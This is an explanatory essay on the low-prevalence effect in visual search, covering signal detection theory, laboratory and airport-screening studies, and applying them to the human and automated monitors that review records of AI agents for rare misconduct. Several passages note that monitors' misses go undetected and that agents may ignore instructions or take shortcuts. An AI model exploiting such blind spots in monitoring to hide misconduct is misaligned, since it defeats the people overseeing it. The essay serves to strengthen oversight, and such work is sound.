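# The low-prevalence effect in visual search, and whether it explains missing rare signs of dangerous AI

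## How rarity changes a searcher's answers

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people doing a visual search to miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. This happens mostly because they demand more evidence before they answer "present". Changes in how well they can see explain little of the effect.

Modern research on the effect began with a 2005 experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, and no reliable change in people's ability to tell images with a target from images without one.

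A similar job now exists in the oversight of AI. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code on their own, leave records of what they did, and people read some of those records to look for misconduct. If serious misconduct is rare in the records and trivial incidents are common, do the readers drift towards answering "nothing here", as laboratory volunteers do? To answer that, we need more than an analogy. We need a way to tell when extra misses are a mistake and when they are the right response to rarity, and signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists borrowed from electronics, provides one.

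### Four outcomes and two curves

The target is what the searcher is looking for, such as a gun, a tumour or a serious act of misbehaviour by an AI system. Prevalence is the share of examined items that contain a target. For each item, the searcher answers that a target is present or absent, and either answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Searcher answers "present" | Searcher answers "absent" |
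|---|---|---|
| Item contains a target | hit | miss |
| Item contains no target | false alarm | correct rejection |

The miss rate is the share of items with targets that the searcher misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of items without targets that the searcher wrongly flags. When targets are rare, the same percentage stands for very different numbers of items. If 100 of 10,000 items contain targets, a 10% miss rate means 10 missed targets, while a 10% false-alarm rate means 990 false alarms.

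Errors happen because the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with an invented eye clinic that tests for glaucoma by measuring the pressure inside the eye. Healthy eyes in the example have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. To treat like cases alike, a clinician picks a cut-off, say 30, and answers "present" for any reading at or above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more glaucoma but wrongly diagnoses more healthy patients, and raising it does the opposite.

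Signal detection theory represents a searcher's evidence with two overlapping bell curves. One shows how often items without a target produce each amount of evidence, and the other shows the same for items with a target. In the simplest version, both curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the searcher's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The curves coincide at d′ = 0, so the searcher can only guess, and they barely overlap at d′ = 4.

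The criterion, written c, is the point on the scale at which the searcher starts to answer "present". It is zero midway between the two peaks, where the curves cross. A searcher with a positive c is conservative and needs strong evidence to answer "present", while one with a negative c is liberal and does so on weak evidence. Sensitivity depends on things like image quality and the searcher's eyesight and attention, but the criterion is largely under the searcher's control, as Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) note in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*.

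The term "sensitivity" can be confusing because in medicine it usually means the hit rate, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The hit rate changes whenever the criterion changes, so a radiologist's sensitivity in this sense can fall by half while d′ stays the same.

### Where the best cut-off lies

Suppose an item yields an amount of evidence x. The likelihood ratio is the height of the target curve at x divided by the height of the no-target curve at x. It measures how likely an item with a target is to produce that evidence, relative to an item without one.

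By Bayes' rule, the odds of a target after looking are the odds before looking multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds before looking are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, they are 1 to 99, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to only about 1 to 20, not 5 to 1.

Costs enter next. The net cost of a false alarm is the difference between raising a needless alarm and correctly staying quiet, and the net cost of a miss is the difference between missing a target and finding it. On average the searcher does better to answer "present" whenever the probability of a target, times the net cost of a miss, exceeds the probability of no target, times the net cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule. Answer "present" when

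**likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (net cost of a false alarm)/(net cost of a miss)**

Swets and colleagues credit the result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. When the two bell curves have equal width, the likelihood ratio keeps rising along the scale, so it reaches the required value at exactly one point. Maniscalco and colleagues calculate that point by dividing the natural logarithm of the right-hand side by d′.

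**best c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (net cost of a false alarm)/(net cost of a miss)] / d′**

For a searcher with d′ = 2, each peak lies one standard deviation from the midpoint. If half of the items contain a target and the two errors are equally bad, the bracket equals 1, its logarithm is zero and the best cut-off is the midpoint. About 16% of the target curve lies below that point, so the searcher misses about 16% of targets. The searcher also raises a false alarm on about 16% of the other items.

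If prevalence falls to 1% and a miss is still as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must be 99 times as likely under "target" as under "no target" before "present" becomes the better answer. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing by 2 puts the cut-off at 2.3, well beyond the peak of the target curve. About 90% of targets fall below this cut-off. In 10,000 items, the searcher finds 10 of the 100 targets and raises 5 false alarms.

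The conservative cut-off gives the searcher the highest possible percentage of correct answers. Staying at the midpoint would catch 84 targets but produce about 1,570 false alarms. Even so, the searcher with the conservative cut-off is right on 99.05% of items, while somebody who answered "absent" every time without looking would be right on 99%. When targets are rare, searching barely improves the overall percentage correct. Swets and colleagues consider that percentage a poor goal because it ignores the balance between correct "present" and correct "absent" answers.

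If a miss is instead 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two fractions in the rule cancel, the cut-off returns to the midpoint, and misses return to 16%. But precision, the share of "present" answers that are correct, falls to about 5%, because only 84 of the about 1,655 items the searcher marks "present" contain a target.

The same searcher, with d′ = 2, under four sets of conditions:

| Prevalence | Net cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
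|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 56% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 5% |

Because the formula divides by d′, rarity shifts a good searcher's cut-off less than a poor one's. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms equally bad, a searcher who maximises accuracy misses about 51% of targets if d′ = 3 and about 20% if d′ = 4. Clearer images or better training would therefore reduce misses even without anyone persuading the searcher to be less conservative.

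### When a conservative shift is an error

The searcher who misses 90% of targets in the example is answering correctly if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The same answers to the same images would be a serious error if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For this reason, Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a cut-off can be optimal only for a stated goal. Finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare therefore doesn't show that they are biased. To show that, an investigator has to compare the cut-off people used with the best cut-off given how bad each kind of error is.

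In medical and security screening, a miss is plainly worse than a false alarm, and Wolfe argues that fewer false alarms do not easily make up for more misses in searches for cancer or for threats at airports. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who moves from a strict cut-off to a lenient one, which raises the hit rate from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 50%. Wolfe puts the prevalence of breast cancer in North American screening at three or four per 1,000 women. At 3.5 per 1,000, the lenient cut-off would find about 5 more cancers in every 10,000 women and wrongly alarm about 2,990 more. The lenient cut-off is better only if a missed cancer is at least about 570 times as bad as a needless alarm. It may be, but that is a judgement about medicine and about what people value, and experiments on vision cannot settle it.

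In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) tested whether people take rewards and penalties into account when they search. They paid volunteers to detect a familiar object in cluttered scenes, and varied both how often it appeared and what the volunteers gained or lost by finding or missing it. Rarer targets lowered the detection rate, and larger rewards for finding them restored it. A model of a searcher who maximises expected reward predicted the volunteers' detection rates across all the conditions. Earlier studies had found people less than optimal, which the researchers attribute to an assumption that a payoff twice as large feels twice as large. When they allowed for how their volunteers perceived the sums, they found behaviour close to optimal.

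In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that unequal rewards helped people to find rare targets quickly and accurately, but that prevalence had the stronger influence when the two pulled in opposite directions. People may have given too little weight to costs, but an ideal searcher could also follow prevalence. The rule multiplies a ratio of odds by a ratio of costs, so prevalence decides the answer when the first ratio is more extreme than the second.

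Other researchers doubt that searchers weigh how bad each error is at all. Schwark and colleagues, in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), suggest that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. At 50% prevalence this habit leads to the neutral midpoint, so nobody would notice it. At 1% prevalence a searcher with d′ = 2 who followed it would make about 68 of each error in 10,000 items, a miss rate of 68%. That cut-off would be right only if a miss were about five times as bad as a false alarm. If the payoffs change, a searcher who weighs how bad each error is should move the cut-off, while one who only balances the number of errors should not. The paid volunteers moved theirs. This suggests that error-balancing is not the full explanation, at least where somebody has spelled out the payoffs in advance, which few real workplaces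 do.

The bell-curve model also leaves out how a person searching a crowded X-ray decides when to stop looking, because it treats the evidence from each item as arriving all at once. A leading account of the low-prevalence effect, which Caruso and colleagues describe, therefore adds a quitting threshold to the criterion. This threshold is how long a searcher looks before giving up and answering "absent". Someone who gives up before reaching the tumour will miss it however liberal their criterion is.

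### What to ask of each case

The rule for the best cut-off also shows what we need to know about a case before calling its misses a bias: who searches, how rare the target is, whether the searcher knows that rate, whether anyone ever learns the correct answer, and how bad each kind of error is.

Training affects a searcher's sensitivity, d′, which determines how far rarity should move the cut-off. Radiologists are too busy to read thousands of images in a laboratory, as Wolfe explains, so much of the evidence comes from people with no training in the task. When the items are records of AI behaviour, the searcher is the reviewer, a person who decides what each record shows. An automated system called a monitor often reads the records first and flags the suspicious ones. Many monitors are themselves AI models, and each has its own sensitivity and cut-off.

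How rare the target is depends on whether one counts all records or only those a monitor flags for review. If 1% of records contain serious misbehaviour and the monitor has d′ = 2 and a neutral cut-off, about 5% of the records it flags will contain it, and that is the prevalence the reviewer faces. Prevalence also depends on what qualifies as a target. A bag without a weapon usually contains nothing worth reporting, but a record without serious misbehaviour may still show an agent ignoring an instruction or taking a clumsy shortcut. The reviewer then has to separate grave incidents from petty ones, which is a different task from finding a target among items with nothing to report, and the laboratory results may not apply to it.

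To apply the rule correctly, a searcher has to know the prevalence. People who aren't told it have to estimate it from experience, and they may see few or no examples of a rare target. At 1% prevalence, more than a third of searchers would have no target among their first 100 items. Searchers can also go wrong by estimating prevalence from their own answers. In the worked example, the searcher who maximises accuracy answers "present" about 15 times in 10,000 items. Anyone who took that as the true rate would put prevalence at 0.15% instead of 1%, raise the cut-off again, and miss nearly 99% of targets. Estimating prevalence is especially hard for reviewers of AI behaviour, because possibly no one knows the true rate of serious misconduct, and it may change with each new model.

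Fields differ greatly in how well they can establish the truth. Swets and colleagues rate medicine as quite good because surgeons and pathologists can examine the tissue, although often the only proof that a patient was healthy is years without symptoms. They rate lie detection as poor because courts can convict the wrong people and even confessions can be false. They also warn that the test being studied should not help determine the truth it is scored against, and that if only advanced cases get a definite diagnosis, the sample of known cases will contain too many easy ones.

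Both warnings apply to the review of AI behaviour. A "present" answer leads to an investigation, which may expose a false alarm, while an "absent" answer usually ends the review. If investigators open only the records that a monitor flagged, the monitor's misses will never show up in its score, and the confirmed incidents will tend to be the blatant ones. Planting records of known misconduct among the real records would test both reviewers and monitors, provided the planted misconduct is as hard to spot as real misconduct.

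It matters who bears the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm about an AI agent takes up a reviewer's afternoon and perhaps an engineer's, and it may delay a product. A miss may do no harm, or it may let a dangerous pattern of behaviour continue until it harms people outside the company. The reviewer feels the burden of false alarms at once but may never hear of a miss, so a cut-off that suits the reviewer can be far too high for everybody else, even if the reviewer applies the rule perfectly. We can't put exact figures on these consequences, but the rule doesn't need them. Swets and colleagues observe that someone who can't put a value on each outcome separately can estimate the ratio instead.

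## The 2005 baggage experiment and the search for its cause

Modern research on the effect began with an experiment that imitated airport screening. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Each display showed a few everyday objects on a noisy background, roughly like the contents of a suitcase on an X-ray screen. Volunteers searched each display for a tool, such as a hammer. They answered "present" or "absent" and then learned whether they were right.

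The researchers varied only how often a tool appeared. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. A hammer was no harder to see at 1% prevalence than at 50%, so the volunteers must have been searching or answering differently.

At 1% prevalence, a volunteer has to search 2,000 displays to see 20 targets, and even then each extra miss adds five percentage points to that person's miss rate. Most later researchers used slightly more common targets. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, most low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of displays.

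Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner attributed the misses to volunteers searching too fast. People who search one display after another speed up a little after right answers and slow down after a mistake. Mistakes come often enough to keep them slow when targets are common, but when targets are rare, a volunteer may correctly answer "absent" a hundred times in a row and have no reason to slow down. On this account, volunteers eventually gave up on a display in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool.

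Haste can't be the whole cause, because making people take their time isn't enough to cure the effect. Much of what psychologists now know about the effect comes from finding out why.

### Slips of the hand

Someone who has just pressed the "absent" key 200 times may press it again just as they notice a hammer. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested how many misses are such slips. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each person searched 1,400 displays, some at 50% prevalence, some at 10% and most at 2%. The instructions compared the task to airport security and told participants to keep things moving but let no tool through.

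Half of the volunteers had an extra key that let them reverse their last answer if they realised, after the next display had appeared, that it was wrong. The miss rates were as follows.

| Prevalence | People without the key | People with the key, first answers | People with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At first, people with the key missed about as many tools as people without it, but they then corrected most of their misses of the rarest tools. As prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, the miss rate rose by 19 percentage points for their first answers but by only 6 for their corrected answers. Response times also suggested that people noticed some of their misses. After missing a rare tool, volunteers without the key spent 161 milliseconds longer on the next display than on the one just before the tool,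 even though nobody had told them they had missed anything.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their data don't establish this. Even counting corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as the tools became rarer. With ten people who each met 20 of the rarest tools, the statistical test couldn't distinguish that rise from chance, but didn't rule out a real effect. The task was also easy and quick, with separate objects on a white background and average response times under three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explain misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

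Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in a 2009 paper, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They also let volunteers correct their answers, but used a harder search through simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers corrected some of their errors but still missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare. In an X-ray image, objects overlap and a knife seen edge-on may look like a pen. A correction key helps someone who saw the knife and pressed the wrong button, but not someone who mistook the knife for a pen.

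In *Why do we miss rare targets?* (2008), Rich and colleagues had already found a way to separate the two kinds of error. They compared a nearly effortless search, for a horizontal line among vertical ones, with a laborious search for a T among Ls. Rarity raised the miss rate in both. When the researchers made people wait before they could answer, the effect disappeared from the easy search but not from the hard one. So people had mostly been pressing the wrong key in the easy search, while in the hard search they seemed to be giving up before they found the target.

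Slips of the hand therefore do occur and may account for most of the effect in a fast, easy task, but the searches that matter in practice are rarely that easy.

### Cures that should have worked

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and five colleagues tried several remedies, including a "speeding ticket" that penalized volunteers for answering too quickly. Volunteers slowed down, but their miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that this might not be a fair test, because watching the clock may have distracted people from searching, some may have waited before they began to search, and the delay may have been too short to overcome the urge to press "absent". These objections are reasonable, but Rich and colleagues' enforced wait also failed to remove the effect from hard searches.

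Researchers also tried adding a common target to the rare one, to keep volunteers expecting something. This worked when both targets belonged to the same category. People told to look for any tool found more of the rare tools if another tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the bags didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them, because it gave them no reason to expect a gun. Volunteers in that experiment answered "present" nearly half the time, so a habit of answering "absent" can't explain why the gun was hard to find.

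In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence in visual search* (2010), Kunar, Rich and Wolfe had volunteers look for a T among Ls, showing them half of the letters first and then the other half. The halves were the left and right sides of the display in one version and were mixed together in another. The effect persisted, although smaller portions might have encouraged people to search each one more thoroughly. The 2007 researchers had one success, when they put short bursts of common targets between long stretches of rare ones.

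They also found that, in signal detection terms, rarity had made volunteers more conservative but no worse at telling bags with a threat from bags without one. A later meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports this. It found an average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1) and a change in d′ of 0.13, which could easily be chance. The true criterion shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. The meta-analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons for lack of data.

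Shifting the criterion may be the right response to rarity, so it matters where people's criteria started and how far they moved. Fleck and Mitroff's averages allow a rough estimate of both. Among people without the correction key, the miss rate rose from 10% at 50% prevalence to 31% at 2%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. These rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at both levels, while c rises from about 0.6 to about 1.4.

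Someone with the same d′ who wanted only to maximise the percentage of correct answers would have set c at 0 when half of the displays contained a tool, missing 3% of the tools, and at about 1.0 when 2% did, missing 20%. The volunteers missed 10% and 31%, so they were too conservative at both prevalence levels even if a miss was no worse than a false alarm, and their instructions had stressed the importance of letting no tool through.

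Their criterion moved by about 0.8, though, while the ideal searcher's would have moved by about 1.0, so these volunteers did not overreact to rarity. They demanded too much evidence from the start, which led to far more misses when tools became rare. The estimate is rough because each false-alarm rate is based on only six or seven false alarms. It also treats a whole display as a single piece of evidence, although people look at its objects one after another and can stop before the last.

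### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert based a better explanation on that last point in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010). They began with an experiment in which almost every bag contained a threat.

They reasoned that if people miss rare targets because they give the same answer so often that it becomes quick and careless, then at 98% prevalence, when the common answer is "present", that answer should become quick and careless instead. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes, volunteers did raise more false alarms, but their "present" answers came no faster than usual. Their rare "absent" answers became much slower.

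To explain the asymmetry, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that a searcher makes two kinds of decision, each with its own threshold. A search goes like this:

1. The searcher's attention settles on one item in the display.
2. The searcher judges whether the item is a target. If the evidence reaches the identification threshold, the searcher answers "present" and the search is over.
3. If the evidence falls short, the searcher rejects the item and moves on to another. Meanwhile, the urge to give up grows.
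4. If that urge reaches the quitting threshold before any item has passed as a target, the searcher answers "absent".

The identification threshold works like the criterion in signal detection theory, but it applies to each item rather than to the whole display. When targets become rare, people raise this threshold, so they reject some targets they have looked at. They also lower the quitting threshold, so they stop before examining others. When targets are very common, both thresholds move the other way.

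This explains the response times at 98% prevalence. How soon people answer "present" depends mainly on when their attention reaches the target, and prevalence has little effect on that. The quitting threshold determines how long they search before answering "absent", so someone nearly certain that a bag contains a threat will keep looking for a long time before concluding that it doesn't.

In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence smoothly over 1,000 bags. As threats became rarer, the volunteers' criterion rose and they answered "absent" sooner. Both changes reversed as threats became more common. Their d′ and the time they took to answer "present" did not follow prevalence. This result is hard to explain with a single threshold for the whole display, because moving that threshold should change the speed of both answers.

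False-alarm rates provide another argument for a separate identification threshold. If people only stopped searching sooner, they would find fewer targets but also have fewer chances to mistake a harmless item for one, so hits and false alarms should fall by similar proportions. The same should happen if people searched normally but sometimes pressed "absent" by mistake, because those mistakes would replace both correct and incorrect "present" answers.

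In practice, false alarms fall proportionally much further than hits do. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 volunteers' hit rate, corrected for false alarms, fell from 58% at 50% prevalence to 40% at 10%, a drop of about a third. Their false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, a drop of four-fifths. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, hits fell by about a quarter and false alarms by more than nine-tenths. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the false alarms at 50% prevalence may also have been slips by people used to pressing "present". But a gap this wide is hard to explain unless people also demanded more evidence before deciding that an item they looked at was a target.

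### Targets that people look at and do not see

Eye-tracking cameras can separate the two kinds of miss because they record which items a person looked at before answering. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker in which 10% of displays contained a target. Volunteers had never looked at the target in 76% of the misses, and had looked at it but still answered "absent" in the other 24%.

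We can apply such a split to the 2005 experiment, where volunteers missed 30% of the tools at 1% prevalence. If three-quarters of those misses were tools they never looked at, the volunteers looked at about 77 of every 100 tools and recognised 70 of them. Persuading them to inspect every object would then have helped them find many more tools, but they would still have missed about 9%.

The split varies from task to task. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) describes four experiments in which people searched for two kinds of target at once, teddy bears and butterflies. One kind was common and the other rare, but half of all trials contained a target, so nobody could get into the habit of answering "absent". People looked straight at rare targets and failed to report them on 12% to 34% of trials, depending on the condition. In some of the experiments, the pictures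 appeared in rapid succession and the sequence ended by itself, so volunteers could not quit early. They still missed more of the rare targets.

Eye movements also show that people quit sooner when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, searchers look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer.

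The quitting threshold also depends on how long targets take to find. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments in which researchers controlled this time by secretly adding a target to the display while volunteers were searching. When targets turned up after about two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner than they did without this manipulation, a reduction of 25%. They also looked at fewer items than people whose targets turned up after four seconds. People seem to learn how long a successful search takes and stop soon after that time has passed. This could be dangerous where easy targets are common and serious ones take longer to find, because people would learn from the easy ones to stop too early.

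### Searches without an end

Sonar operators and guards monitoring security cameras watch a changing picture and respond only when something appears, so they never answer "absent" and have no separate search to quit. If early quitting caused three-quarters of misses, rarity should increase misses much less in this kind of work.

In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley had volunteers watch a series of patterns of circles and respond whenever one circle was slightly larger than the rest. The patterns changed automatically, and nobody had to report that a pattern contained no target. The volunteers missed a higher proportion of the larger circles when these were rare.

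Becker and colleagues directly compared searches of still and moving displays. Their volunteers looked for a letter among 24 similar shapes. In the still version, each display stayed on the screen for six seconds, regardless of the volunteer's response. In the moving version, the shapes drifted continuously for 24 minutes. For some volunteers, the target appeared in 40% of the still displays or six-second stretches of the animation, and for others it appeared in 10%.

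Averaged over the still and moving versions, people found 48.4% of the more common targets and 43.5% of the rarer ones. The published averages imply a drop of about four percentage points with still displays and about six with moving ones. In a second experiment, everyone looked for two letters, one at 40% prevalence and the other at 10%. Half of the displays contained a target, so people had no reason to quit sooner. They found 41.4% of the more common letter and 36.8% of the rarer one, and the gap was again about as large with moving shapes as with still ones.

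Becker and colleagues argue that the threshold for looking directly at an item explains these results better than quitting does. In many theories of search, each item in view produces activation, which is stronger the more the item resembles the target, and people look directly only at items whose activation is high enough. If rarity raises this threshold, people will pass over more targets without looking at them, however long they search.

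That is a plausible addition to the two-threshold account, but the experiments don't show that quitting is unimportant. The drops were small compared with the 23 points of the 2005 experiment, and the margins of error could hide a real difference between still and moving displays. More importantly, people in the still version gained nothing by quitting, because the next display came no sooner, whereas an airport screener or a volunteer in an ordinary experiment finishes sooner by giving up early. Even so, the volunteers in the first experiment pressed "absent" about a quarter of a second sooner when targets were rarer. Rarity therefore seems to increase misses even where nobody can quit, and it probably increases them more where people can.

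Becker's group later found further evidence that where people choose to look matters. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed occasional test displays with known targets into a search for rare letters, and told volunteers afterwards how they had done. This reduced the effect. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew volunteers' attention towards shapes that shared features with the target, rather than making them inspect more items or demand less evidence. When volunteers searched for both a T and an O, each test letter helped mainly with finding that letter. Someone who prepares for one kind of rare target this way may therefore be no better prepared for another.

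A narrower gap between the miss rates for rare and common targets doesn't always mean that people are finding more of the rare ones. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (2025), volunteers watched moving scenes for events that had either a 25% or a 75% chance of occurring, and missed a larger share of the rarer ones. Some of them also had to respond whenever a red circle flashed on the screen. This extra task narrowed the gap by making people miss more of the common events, without helping them find more of the rare ones.

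### Paying people to find rare targets

If people demand too much evidence and give up too soon, a reward for finding rare targets should help with both. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona found that large enough payments brought detection of rare targets back up. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that two other groups (Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist) got contradictory results.

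Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent studied a more realistic task in that paper, in which people look for several things at once. An airport screener, for example, often finds forbidden bottles of liquid and almost never finds a gun, but a gun matters far more. Their volunteers, 36 in each experiment, looked for three different targets under a time limit and earned points towards entries in a £25 lottery. In one experiment the rarer targets were worth more points, and in another all three were worth the same. Making the rarer targets worth more reduced the low-prevalence effect but did not remove it.

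People found the valuable rare targets sooner as well as more often. If the extra points had only made people search longer, they would have found more of the rare targets, but not sooner. It seems more likely that they began to look for the valuable targets first. But attention is limited, so people who look for the gun first may be more likely to miss the bottle.

Time may also matter. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Hadjipanayi and her co-authors discuss, volunteers collected targets from crowded displays and decided for themselves when to move on. When the rarest targets were worth the most, people preferred them despite their rarity. A person under a deadline may not be able to do the same. None of these experiments can show how people would respond to real stakes. A ticket in a £25 lottery is a weak incentive, but it comes promptly, while a screener may never learn about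 a gun that got through.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people also miss fewer rare targets when they care about the task for its own sake.

### Asking for the most suspicious item

If both thresholds cause misses, a task that needs neither might help. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes such a task, called similarity search. On every trial, volunteers picked the item that looked most like a target, even if the display contained no target. They no longer said whether a target was present, and they needed no training.

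In three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, ordinary instructions produced strong low-prevalence effects. When the researchers used the new instructions with the same displays, they could not detect the effect.

The two-threshold account explains why this should work. A person who has to choose something from every display can't answer "absent", so they can't end the search without picking an item. They also don't have to decide whether the best candidate is good enough, only that it is better than the rest. Picking the most target-like item also keeps people comparing all the items, and it may direct their attention much as Becker's test displays did.

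Most real searches, however, require a yes-or-no decision. A screener who has picked out the most gun-like object in every bag must still decide which bags to open. *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* tested the effect of adding this decision. Volunteers clicked on the most T-like shape in a display, and some of them then also said whether it was a T. Clicking could still reduce the low-prevalence effect in some circumstances, but the effect reappeared in the yes-or-no answers. When Ts were rare, people were less likely to accept the T they had just picked out.

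The researchers repeated the test with videos filmed on the road. Volunteers clicked on the most hazardous place in the scene and then said whether a driver would need to respond to it. They located hazards equally well whether hazards were common or rare, but when hazards were rare, they more often decided that no response was necessary.

This is the clearest evidence that finding a target and accepting it as one are separate steps, and that rarity can affect the second even when the first succeeds. A company could apply the technique by asking the people who review its AI agents to pick the most worrying record in every batch, instead of passing or failing each record separately. That might stop them from missing a serious case. But somebody would still have to decide whether the chosen record was serious enough to act on, and people in the road experiment went wrong at that step, when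 the cursor was already on the hazard.

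## Airport screeners and the rarest threats

Most of the volunteers in these experiments had only just learned their task, whereas airport screeners are trained for theirs and work under different rules. Screeners either clear a bag or reject it, and they can reject a bag simply because it is too cluttered for them to rule out a weapon, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A colleague then usually searches the bag by hand, so a false alarm causes a delay of only a few minutes. But passengers are waiting, and screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image.

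In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and two colleagues tested whether training protects people from the low-prevalence effect. The test was part of the final evaluation of 125 newly trained US airport officers. Each officer searched five blocks of simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers learned after each answer whether they were right. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

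The officers missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare, just as untrained volunteers do. Threats were rare again in the fifth block, but the officers did better than in the first three blocks and used a more liberal criterion for reporting a threat. The effect of the fourth block, in which threats were common, lasted through at least the fifth.

The design can't show whether the officers changed because threats had been common or because they had finally been given feedback. They also knew that the test counted towards their evaluation, which may have made them more careful than on an ordinary shift. New officers also haven't yet spent years looking at harmless bags. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) found the usual prevalence effect in working screeners too, during an hour-long laboratory test.

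It is less clear whether rarity also affects how well screeners can tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. Becker and colleagues list the 2013 study among those in which prevalence changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. But the usual measure, d′, assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Buser cites several studies suggesting that for X-ray images the target curve is wider. In that case d′ changes whenever the criterion moves, even if the screener's ability stays the same. An alternative measure, d_a, corrects for this:

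**d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]**

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, and s is the width of the no-target curve divided by the width of the target curve. If s is 1, the formula gives d′. For X-ray images, researchers have found that about 0.6 fits better. The choice of s can change the conclusion. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers had a d′ of about 3.7 whether tools were common or rare, but with s at 0.6 their d_a would fall from about 3.3 when tools were common to about 3.0 when they were rare. The volunteers weren't looking at X-rays, so 0.6 may be wrong for them, but the example shows that a constant d′ doesn't prove constant ability.

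### One bag in a thousand

Even at 1% prevalence, weapons are far more common than bombs in real luggage. Laboratories can't go much lower because, at one target in 1,000 images, a volunteer would need about 33 hours to see 20 targets, even at six seconds per image.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got around this by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated luggage for prohibited items. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) puts the number of searches at 20 million, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* puts it at about 200 million. Even in 20 million searches, an item that turns up in one bag in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times.

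Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates.

In the 2005 baggage experiment, the miss rate also rose as targets became rarer, but less steeply, by 13 or 14 percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence. If the trend continued, volunteers would miss about 44% of targets at a prevalence of one in 1,000, while the players missed 73% of their rarest items.

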